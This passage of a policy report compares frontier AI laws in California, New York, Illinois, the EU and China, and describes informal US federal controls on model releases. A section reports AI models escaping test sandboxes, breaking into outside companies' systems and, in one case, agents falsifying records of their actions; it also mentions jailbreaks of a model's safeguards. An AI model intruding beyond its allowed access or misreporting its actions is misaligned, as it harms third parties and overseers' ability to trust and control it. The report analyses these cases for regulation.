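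The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This protection does not cover employees who take the same concern to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

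The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about it. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and at most 0.01% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Smaller frontier developers have duties under the law but do not face these penalties, and the law does not let the state stop a release.

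### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger law. Its 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the prohibition and cut the fines by 90%. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the final version as more in line with California's law. New York used California's law as a model, although it was milder than the bill New York's legislators had already passed.

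New York still went further than California in some ways. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and large developers will pay for the office. It can write rules that require further reporting, so it will not need new legislation each time it finds a gap.

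A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the office. The statement covers only the company's identity, owners and contacts, and the office does not judge the model, so the requirement is only a little like licensing. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a whole year, which is less than 0.1% of any large developer's annual revenue.

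Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe annual independent third-party audits as the main way it goes beyond the other two laws. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
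|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
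| First official summary of incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor may see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer can bar it from taking notes or removing anything. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

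The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mostly means whether it has kept its own promises. Suppose a developer's framework promises that a committee will review the results of biological weapons tests before each release, but does not say what result would block a release. If the committee sees an alarming result and approves the model anyway, the auditor could truthfully report that the developer followed its framework.

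There may also be too few auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence. The delay until 2028 gives firms time to build that expertise, but AI could change a lot before then.

Differences between state AI laws have not yet put much pressure on companies to seek a single national law, unlike the earlier differences between state chemical laws. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, but Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply with the California and New York laws to need only modest adjustments before the audits begin. The states also agree on the most important definitions. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules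 by the think tank CSIS, disagreements over definitions and scope have often been significant obstacles to legislation. The shared wording could make a federal law easier to write.

### Europe's stronger powers

The EU's AI Act covers more models and gives its regulator more power. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must normally also test the models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

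The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of about $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

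The EU combines disclosure with a power to block models, although developers do not need permission before release. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta declined to sign. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, explains that the Commission plans to focus on whether signatories follow the code. Four months of enforcement is too little to judge how well this works.

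### Safety frameworks before and after the law

According to SB 53's own findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported enough. The law's main change was to let the attorney general sue a large developer for breaking its own framework.

The early frameworks were weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or specified which AI capabilities would make them pause development.

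This result can help in designing a licensing system because it separates safeguards that some company has already adopted from those no company has tried. An agency could get to 52% by making every company match the best existing promises. But the researchers graded written policies and did not test whether companies followed them.

AI companies were also becoming less open overall before SB 53 took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies out of 100 on what they disclosed about their models, from training data to effects after release. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be because the index added new questions and several companies it had not scored before.

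Both studies appeared in December 2025, so they provide a baseline for judging SB 53. Even if every developer complied fully, much of what the index measures would not improve, because the law does not require companies to disclose their training data or computing power.

Companies also have a reason to write their frameworks cautiously when the state can enforce them. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its broader Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Promises that appear only in the voluntary policy may be harder for the attorney general to enforce, although the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk could still apply.

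A dispute over an OpenAI model shows how much the wording of a developer's framework matters. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards to keep the model from acting against OpenAI's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied.

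The case supports disclosure in one respect, because an outside group could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it published about the model. But to settle the matter, someone would have to decide what the framework meant and how independently the model could work. A licensing agency could have asked OpenAI to clarify the wording before the release.

### What outsiders cannot see

The public cannot look up how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Summaries of internal risks and employees' reports to the attorney general are also exempt. The first official summaries are due from January 2027 and will contain only anonymous totals. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to leave out details that would reveal which company had an accident.

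Enforcement may also be hard to see. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only in court. A lawsuit would be public, but an inquiry or a warning letter might not be.

Confidentiality may make developers more willing to describe weaknesses, because rivals and criminals cannot read about them, and a licensing agency would need confidential information anyway. But California's officials have limited ways to use what they receive. LawAI notes that an incident report needs to contain little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, and that SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services order a follow-up report or technical investigation. The internal summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a developer can limit what it reveals by doing fewer of them.

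Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has criticised SB 53 for lacking systematic verification. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, considers the law's narrowness its strength. John Bailey takes a position closer to Reason's in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

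A short law that applied to few companies was easy for other states to copy, and it left room for evaluation methods to change. But the law's narrowness does not explain the lack of verification, because the state could check a handful of large developers more easily than hundreds of small ones.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have allowed more outside scrutiny than American law requires. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees' access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

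In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

People who work inside a developer can see how it makes decisions and ask about evidence that never reaches a public report. A future licensing agency could learn from their work which records and tests are worth requiring. But the public may see only part of what these people find, as with METR's redacted report on Anthropic.

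The arrangements also depend on the developers' consent. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators but gives no evaluator a right of access. Illinois's auditors will have a legal right to see documents, but their job is to check compliance. A law could give qualified evaluators a right of access and have them examine the risks directly.

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to a law that Newsom signed in September 2026 to certify independent verification organisations, which will review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to address them. Certification could help supply the auditors that Illinois needs.

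### Models that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models for hacking ability when they escaped their test environment and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published an account of the incident and told the EU AI Office. LawAI describes two earlier cases that came to light afterwards, one in May involving RubyGems, a public software library, and one in June involving an Australian government health portal.

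Other developers had similar accidents. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had done the same to three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents.

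All three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, with four categories:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

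LawAI reads the second category as covering only harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If a model broke into 20 companies in one incident and did $40 million of damage to each, the total would be $800 million. If nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the incident under any of the first three categories.

The fourth category might cover the Hugging Face case, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their actions. But OpenAI would have had to judge whether this showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which is hard to do with confidence. Public information also doesn't make clear whether the main model involved had used enough computing power to count as a frontier model.

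Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, so they probably fall outside the fourth category. The Meta and Google cases probably do too, unless the models deceived their developers. New York's and Illinois's shorter deadlines would not have helped, because they apply only to reportable incidents.

European law was more useful, though also uncertain. The AI Act defines a serious incident partly as serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. LawAI says the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document is legally binding. The duty to report may also depend on whether a model involved was already on the EU market, and the main model in the Hugging Face case was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

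| Case | How the public learned | Did the state definition cover it? | Did the EU duty cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI published an account | Possibly | Probably, and OpenAI reported it |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | It came to light later | Probably not | Unclear, and OpenAI did not report it |
| Anthropic's four cases | Anthropic published accounts | Probably not | Arguably |
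| Meta | CNN reported it and Meta confirmed it | Probably not | Unclear |
| Google | The Indian Express reported it and Google confirmed it | Probably not | Arguably |

OpenAI reported one of its incidents to the AI Office but not another, and it has not said whether it reported the Australian one. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. If developers can reasonably disagree about what to report, the number of reports each one files will depend partly on how cautious its lawyers are. A licensing agency that compared companies by those numbers could penalise the most honest one.

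The laws may have had some indirect effect, since a company that expects questions from regulators has more reason to publish first. We can't tell from these cases how much that mattered. But an agency that relied only on the incident reports SB 53 clearly requires could have missed nearly all of these cases, even though they are the kind of near miss a disclosure system should collect before a disaster.

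### California's response

The incidents soon led California to reconsider SB 53. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that the order revived parts of SB 1047, including the idea of a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. Newsom also asked officials to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover cases like the Hugging Face breach. In November, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

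The governor's order is the best evidence so far that a disclosure law need not be the last step in regulation. Less than nine months after SB 53 took effect, the governor who had vetoed a stricter bill asked for some of its measures. The order cites revelations about people who apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons and about AI agents that defeated security measures, but it does not attribute these revelations to SB 53's reports. Alarming events determined when the government acted, as they did with drug regulation in 1938 and 1962, but this time officials already had a law to amend and an office that received reports.

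Newsom cannot change the definition by executive order, because it is part of the statute. LawAI recommends that the legislature make certain events reportable even if they cause no harm, including a model getting around its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and the theft of an unreleased model. Its proposal would also require reports of near misses and cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It would let the Office of Emergency Services demand records and testimony, examine the systems involved, and add new kinds of reportable incidents without waiting for another law.

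No state has yet used data reported under these laws to change who they cover. New York and Illinois copied California's computing and revenue thresholds. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider new evidence, international standards, and whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. But according to LawAI, the law does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to share developers' summaries of internal risks. The department may therefore have to review the thresholds without some of the most relevant information that SB 53 collects.

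## Can reporting turn into licensing without a new law?

In 2026 the US government decided when two leading developers could release their newest models, although no AI licensing statute gave it that power. China's internet regulator had gained similar power in 2023 by building on a filing system for ordinary recommendation algorithms. Both governments moved much faster than Congress had with drugs or chemicals. But the American controls had no published test and no clear route of appeal, and China designed its system mainly to control content.

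### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, because of the model's hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these partners were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, traces later federal controls back to this announcement.

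On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which officials would help select. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the access period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

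The order set up a voluntary version of premarket notification and stated that nothing in the section authorised a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security points out that the administration would have needed an existing statute, or a new one from Congress, to create a permit system lawfully.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Under American export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if the technology never leaves the country.

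Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But the tests compared Fable 5 with models anyone could use, so outsiders with the Amazon report could repeat them.

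Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they considered both extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June the government let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The Next Web's *US lifts export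 controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Lutnick said an export licence would no longer be required. Fable 5 had therefore needed an actual licence for 18 days, under rules written for exports.

### OpenAI waits for permission

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI received a request rather than an order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies and postponed its planned public launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved each company's participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI had judged that the model did not reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework, so the delay did not come from any rule the company had published.

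On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. A week later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were starting to decide which organisations could use new frontier models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices themselves.

A White House official told CNBC that the government does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases. This is hard to reconcile with a post by Lutnick, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, about working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

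The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, noted that the public did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

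### Is this licensing?

In both his Lawfare analysis and his Center for American Progress article, Adam Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. He concedes in the article that no single step amounts to licensing. But the administration decided what standard models had to meet, who could use them early and when the public could get them. Conner argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

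People with quite different politics came to the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the testing programme a de facto system of involuntary preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release before turning to export controls, and concludes that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model.

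The licensing label fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. Anthropic's Fable 5 was already on sale when the government acted, so the directive worked like a recall, or a power to block. GPT-5.6 could not go on general release until officials were satisfied, which is how licensing works. Launching without permission would probably have broken no AI law, but OpenAI would have risked an export order of its own.

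Under the informal system, OpenAI waited 12 days for its go-ahead, far less time than a typical FDA drug review takes, though officials had already been looking at GPT-5.6 for about a month. Two models are too few to show how long later reviews would take.

### Evidence without standards

These events support part of the case for disclosure. Anthropic described a dangerous ability in April, and within about nine weeks the government had written an order about that kind of ability and forced a model off the market. Disclosure can push a government to act even when it has campaigned against regulation. The administration had promised to remove burdens from AI developers, and the June order praised slashing "bureaucratic constraints".

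Anthropic published its warning about Mythos voluntarily, and the directive on Fable 5 followed a report by researchers at another company, Amazon. Neither case shows that a legal duty to report would have produced the evidence. A law could still help by giving such researchers an official place to send their findings and requiring the developer to respond.

The bigger gap was in judging the evidence. The government blocked models before it had settled on tests and thresholds, the reverse of the order that supporters of disclosure first want. Officials had access to skilled testers at CAISI but no agreed way to rate the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation. PYMNTS reports that he said the government had not hired the experts it needed and was running an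 opaque, "almost vibes-based system".

Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could discover or obtain it

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first point, because weaker models gave the same help. Officials using such a scale might have asked for a fix and left the model available. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, all of which could gain from a lenient one.

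Blocking the models also made some evidence harder to collect. Chatham House notes that restricting foreign access shut out safety institutes and cyber defenders in allied countries, whose findings American officials could have used. It adds that stopping a model just before release does nothing to control development inside the company.

### The danger of political punishment

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute objects to any approval power because officials can use it to punish companies they dislike. Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the risk is especially high for AI because people use it to produce speech. The article also cites the FDA as an established regulator that has imposed extra reviews for political reasons.

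The Fable 5 case shows why the objection is hard to dismiss. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over military uses of the company's models, and had labelled it a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American company before. Transformer wrote that this history made it hard to tell whether the directive was about safety or an attempt to crush a disliked company.

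Some evidence suggests that the government was motivated by safety. OpenAI, which had no such dispute, also faced restrictions two weeks later. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote during the ban that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). The government lifted the controls after Anthropic changed its safeguards.

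But officials kept mixing safety with politics. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that in September the commerce secretary, whose department had imposed the ban, described Anthropic as "back on the right side". The government never published its reasons for the decision, so nobody outside it could check whether politics played a part.

One reply is that a good statute would make this kind of abuse harder. Londoño accepts much of this, although he thinks an FDA for AI would be a mistake. He writes that a system set up by Congress would have to give public reasons and allow appeals, and that the informal system is in some ways worse than formal licensing. Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict models temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. (The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would put release approval into statute.)

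Court review would be a real change, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on export controls, exempts decisions under it from the usual federal rules on public comment and judicial review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers, but arguing only that the evidence was poor is much harder.

Even so, a right to sue may not be enough, because courts are slow and usually defer to the government on national security. A developer with a one-year lead over its rivals would lose half that lead even if it won its case in six months. Officials could also punish a company by repeatedly asking for more tests, without ever issuing a refusal that the company could challenge. Congress could reduce both problems by making any block expire after a few weeks unless the agency publishes its reasons and a judge agrees to extend it.

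Whether model weights count as speech is also a constitutional question. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the answer unclear but recommends that any licensing system for weights include free-speech protections.

Developers have asked for a law or at least a fixed procedure. Anthropic's June statement supported a government power to block unsafe models under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI objected to making case-by-case access the long-term default. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), both companies pressed the administration to codify its reviews. Chemical companies came to support a stricter federal law partly because the existing rules had become unpredictable, and informal controls on AI may lead developers to do the same.

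### The Joint Commitment

The administration turned to self-regulation in September. After meeting with President Trump on the 29th, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, bring in independent evaluators and have a board committee review progress. The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and continued to oppose federal legislation.

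The September agreement had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies accepted some on 3 December. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. None of these deadlines requires the auditors to finish their work.

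The Joint Commitment could help prepare for licensing, since six large companies will have to find auditors and decide what to show them. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, so the auditors might get a year of practice first. But a company can choose a lenient auditor, and none of the deadlines is for publishing results. As with the early safety frameworks, officials may learn more from the commitments about what companies are willing to promise than about whether their models are safe.

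The agreement could also reduce the pressure for a law. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that it was a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do. If an administration can get voluntary promises from developers, and can threaten export controls when it wants more, it has little reason to ask Congress for a licensing power that would come with public criteria and appeals.

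### How China's filing system became approval

China began with something close to a disclosure duty. Rules that took effect in March 2022 covered algorithms that recommend content, such as those that choose the next video in an app. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider had to file information with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. The filing included the algorithm's type and purpose and the provider's own security assessment. The CAC published its first list of filed algorithms in August 2022, with 30 from companies including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

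The CAC then extended the system to newer technology. Rules that took effect in January 2023 applied filing to "deep synthesis", which includes software for making fake images and voices. In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the agency proposed that companies submit a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public.

The final rules, which took effect on 15 August 2023, still required public services that could influence opinion to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing, but no longer stated that the assessment had to come before launch. Companies waited for clearance anyway. Baidu had unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March, but did not open it to the public until 31 August, when several other Chinese developers also launched theirs. The rules do not apply to models that a company only researches or uses internally.

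Chinese law also distinguishes filing from licensing. The Administrative Licensing Law of 2003 generally prevents government departments from creating new licences through their own rules, but the CAC could require a filing and could decline to complete it. In both countries, officials with limited legal power to create a licence reached much the same result by using a power they already had.

In 2022 Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Sharon Du examined China's algorithm registry and found that companies had to give officials much more information than the public could see, including details of their training data. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Sheehan argued that the successive rules built up officials' expertise and gave them tools they could reuse. The registry was one such tool, since each new rule could rely on an existing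 filing procedure.

China is probably the best example of a government using AI disclosure to prepare for approval. Its generative AI rules came only 17 months after its first filing duty. But the filing system may have affected the form of the controls more than the decision to have them. The Chinese government already licensed many internet and media businesses, and it would almost certainly have controlled public chatbots even without an algorithm registry. Sheehan's account also doesn't measure how much better officials became at judging models.

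The criteria became clearer over time. In early 2024 a Chinese standards committee published security requirements for generative AI that included numerical pass marks. A national standard based on them took effect in November 2025.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample in the 2024 requirements | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
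| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

These figures show that a regulator can set a pass mark early if the harm is common and easy to sample. Most of the risks in the requirements concern content, including political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. The same method would not work for catastrophic risks, because a model could give unacceptable answers to one in ten test questions and still pass. That would be far too lenient if an unacceptable answer were a working design for a biological weapon.

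Published pass marks did not make the process fully predictable either. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials put their own questions to companies' models, and that the process could take months. An employee of one developer said its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, so the company had to ask competitors what to change.

The number of approved services has grown quickly. The CAC had listed 117 generative AI services by the end of March 2024 and 302 by the end of that year, and Chinese officials put the total at more than 700 by the end of 2025. Companies that build an application on a model that has completed its filing can use a simpler local registration. So the system has not kept most developers out of the market, but outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are because the official counts include only successful filings, with no figures for refusals,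 withdrawn applications or waiting times.

China's Cybersecurity Law first mentioned AI in amendments that took effect in January 2026. The amendments call for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision but do not create a licence for AI models, so approval still depends on the filing rules.

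## Do the current proposals lead from disclosure to licensing?

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that disclosure had served its purpose as a first step. He said that when the company backed disclosure laws in 2025, it expected the evidence they produced to help lawmakers aim later rules at the most serious risks. In his view those risks had since arrived, and it was time to "go beyond transparency" to binding regulation. Proposals in Congress range from stronger disclosure to full licensing, but none had become law by early December 2026. Anthropic has also circulated a draft that critics consider much weaker than its June position.

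### Anthropic's June framework and October draft

Amodei compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. The essay bases its proposal on the FAA. A government agency, or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government, would test each model, and the government could stop or reverse a release.

The framework that Amodei's company published with the essay would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Developers would publish regular risk reports, and at least one qualified outside evaluator would publish a review of them. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. According to the framework, Congress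 should not displace state law unless it passes something at least as strong. The framework keeps part of the disclosure-first idea, since policymakers could still "begin with a lighter-touch approach" and tighten it as models and evaluators improve.

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend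 on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects most to three parts of the draft. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The draft would also override the California, New York and Illinois laws and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

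The court stage could keep a dangerous model on sale for weeks. Suppose an evaluator finishes its tests on 1 March and finds that a model can help people make a biological weapon. The evaluator has until 4 March to tell the department. If the department then takes a week to write its own case and the court takes two weeks to decide, the model can stay on sale until 25 March. But a judge might also have stopped the government from suspending Fable 5 on evidence that Anthropic's tests later undercut. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft told the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available.

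Hashim argues more broadly that the draft would forestall stronger regulation. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or models, and the states could no longer legislate on the subject, so only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. In this respect the draft is much like a bill intended as a stable endpoint.

Anthropic told Politico that the draft represented the proposals in its June framework, which is partly true. Both documents limit the blocking power to listed catastrophic risks and include safeguards against officials misusing it. Hashim also credits the draft with good rules on security and automated AI research. But the framework called for qualified evaluators and opposed preemption by a weaker federal law. Anthropic also expected policymakers to start with a light version and tighten it later, and the draft gave no agency the power to do that.

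Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company soon promised changes. Hashim reports that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

### How the FRONTIER Act changed

The FRONTIER Act began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft published on 4 June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LawAI likens the draft's disclosure rules to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and notes that CAISI would also have run an independent audit system. In return, the draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption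 of state laws*, 2026).

Preemption drew opposition from both parties. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

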